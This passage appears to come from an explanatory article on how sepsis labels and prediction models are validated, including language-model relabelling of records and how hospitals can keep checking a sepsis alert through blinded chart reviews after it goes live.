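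Several recent projects try to make the sepsis label more accurate. In *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection*, Borges-Sa, Giglio and colleagues (2026) trained a model on patients whose diagnoses experts had validated prospectively rather than from old records. An expert who assesses a case as it unfolds can ask for information that the chart lacks. The label may still miss sepsis that nobody suspected, depending on how patients come to the experts' attention.

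Large language models can read far more charts than doctors have time for. *AI spots sepsis early using less data* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a preprint on STRIDE, a system that researchers tested on 356,610 encounters at seven hospitals. The researchers used a language model to read discharge summaries and correct the sepsis labels, then tested the trained system on a separate group of patients whose diagnoses physicians had reviewed.

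The version that used eight hours of data had an AUROC of 0.960 in the data used to develop it and 0.878 in the physician-reviewed group. The second figure is the better guide to how well it detects sepsis, though it may be lower partly because the mix of patients was different. Yesil also reports in the preprint that the system still separated the groups well when tested among patients who met the SIRS criteria but didn't have sepsis. This resembles the comparison of equally ill patients, except that SIRS is a rather weak measure of severity.

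At a sensitivity of 80%, the system has a specificity of 78.2%, so it would flag more than one in five patients without sepsis, although Yesil writes that this specificity reduces unnecessary alerts. On a ward where 4% of patients have sepsis, only about 13% of the patients it flagged would have the condition. The discharge summaries reflect what doctors eventually concluded, so patients whose sepsis nobody recognised could still be labelled as not having it.

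Notes written at admission avoid some of that hindsight. A language model extracted patients' first signs and symptoms from more than 93,000 admission notes as accurately as physicians did by hand, according to CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis*. Extraction is easier than diagnosis, though, because the model only has to find what a doctor wrote.

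Other researchers are trying to determine when sepsis began. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* describes a language model system that extracts findings and their timing from 2,139 published case reports. The researchers compared the results with experts' annotations. Better timelines could make time zero less dependent on when someone ordered a culture. But doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so the system also needs testing on ordinary hospital notes.

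The purpose of an automatic reading of medical records also matters. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* reports a randomised trial with 66 emergency physicians in San Diego, some of whom received feedback from a language model on whether their care met the SEP-1 standard. The trial also measured how often experts agreed with the model. Because SEP-1 is a treatment standard, even perfect agreement would not provide a new reference standard for sepsis.

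When a language model labels patients for sepsis, reviewers need to check both the patients it labels as having sepsis and those it doesn't. Checking only one group of automatic labels misses the errors in the other. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) examined software that labels X-rays from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist relabelled 1,200 reports that the software had marked "No Finding", a label that earlier tests had found surprisingly inaccurate. This can show how many of those labels were wrong, but not how many normal X-rays the software had labelled as abnormal.

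### Keep testing after the alert goes live

Once staff can see an alert, the cultures and antibiotics they order in response can add to the recorded Sepsis-3 cases. If the model uses these orders as inputs, they may also raise the next score, which could prompt more tests. Regular blinded chart reviews are therefore more reliable than an AUROC calculated automatically each month.

The number of reviews determines what the hospital can detect. Suppose it reviews 50 flagged patients a month and normally finds sepsis in 28 of them, a PPV of 56%. If the PPV fell to 40%, it would expect to find 20. One month with 20 cases could conceivably be due to chance, but two in a row would be strong evidence of a problem. Sensitivity takes longer to check. Reviewing 50 unflagged patients a month would find only about one missed case, so the hospital would need to combine at least a year of reviews.

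The hospital should also record how many alerts staff receive, how often they respond, and how many alerts arrive before the first order for tests or treatment. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Even accurate alerts would do little good at that rate. A low response rate could also mean that doctors had already acted, so the hospital needs to record the timing too.

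A software update, a new laboratory analyser or a different policy on blood cultures is a reason to repeat the earlier tests at once. Even a change in laboratory opening hours could affect a model that has learned from the time of day. Before switching to a new version, the hospital can run it alongside the old one without showing staff its scores, and check both against the same chart reviews.
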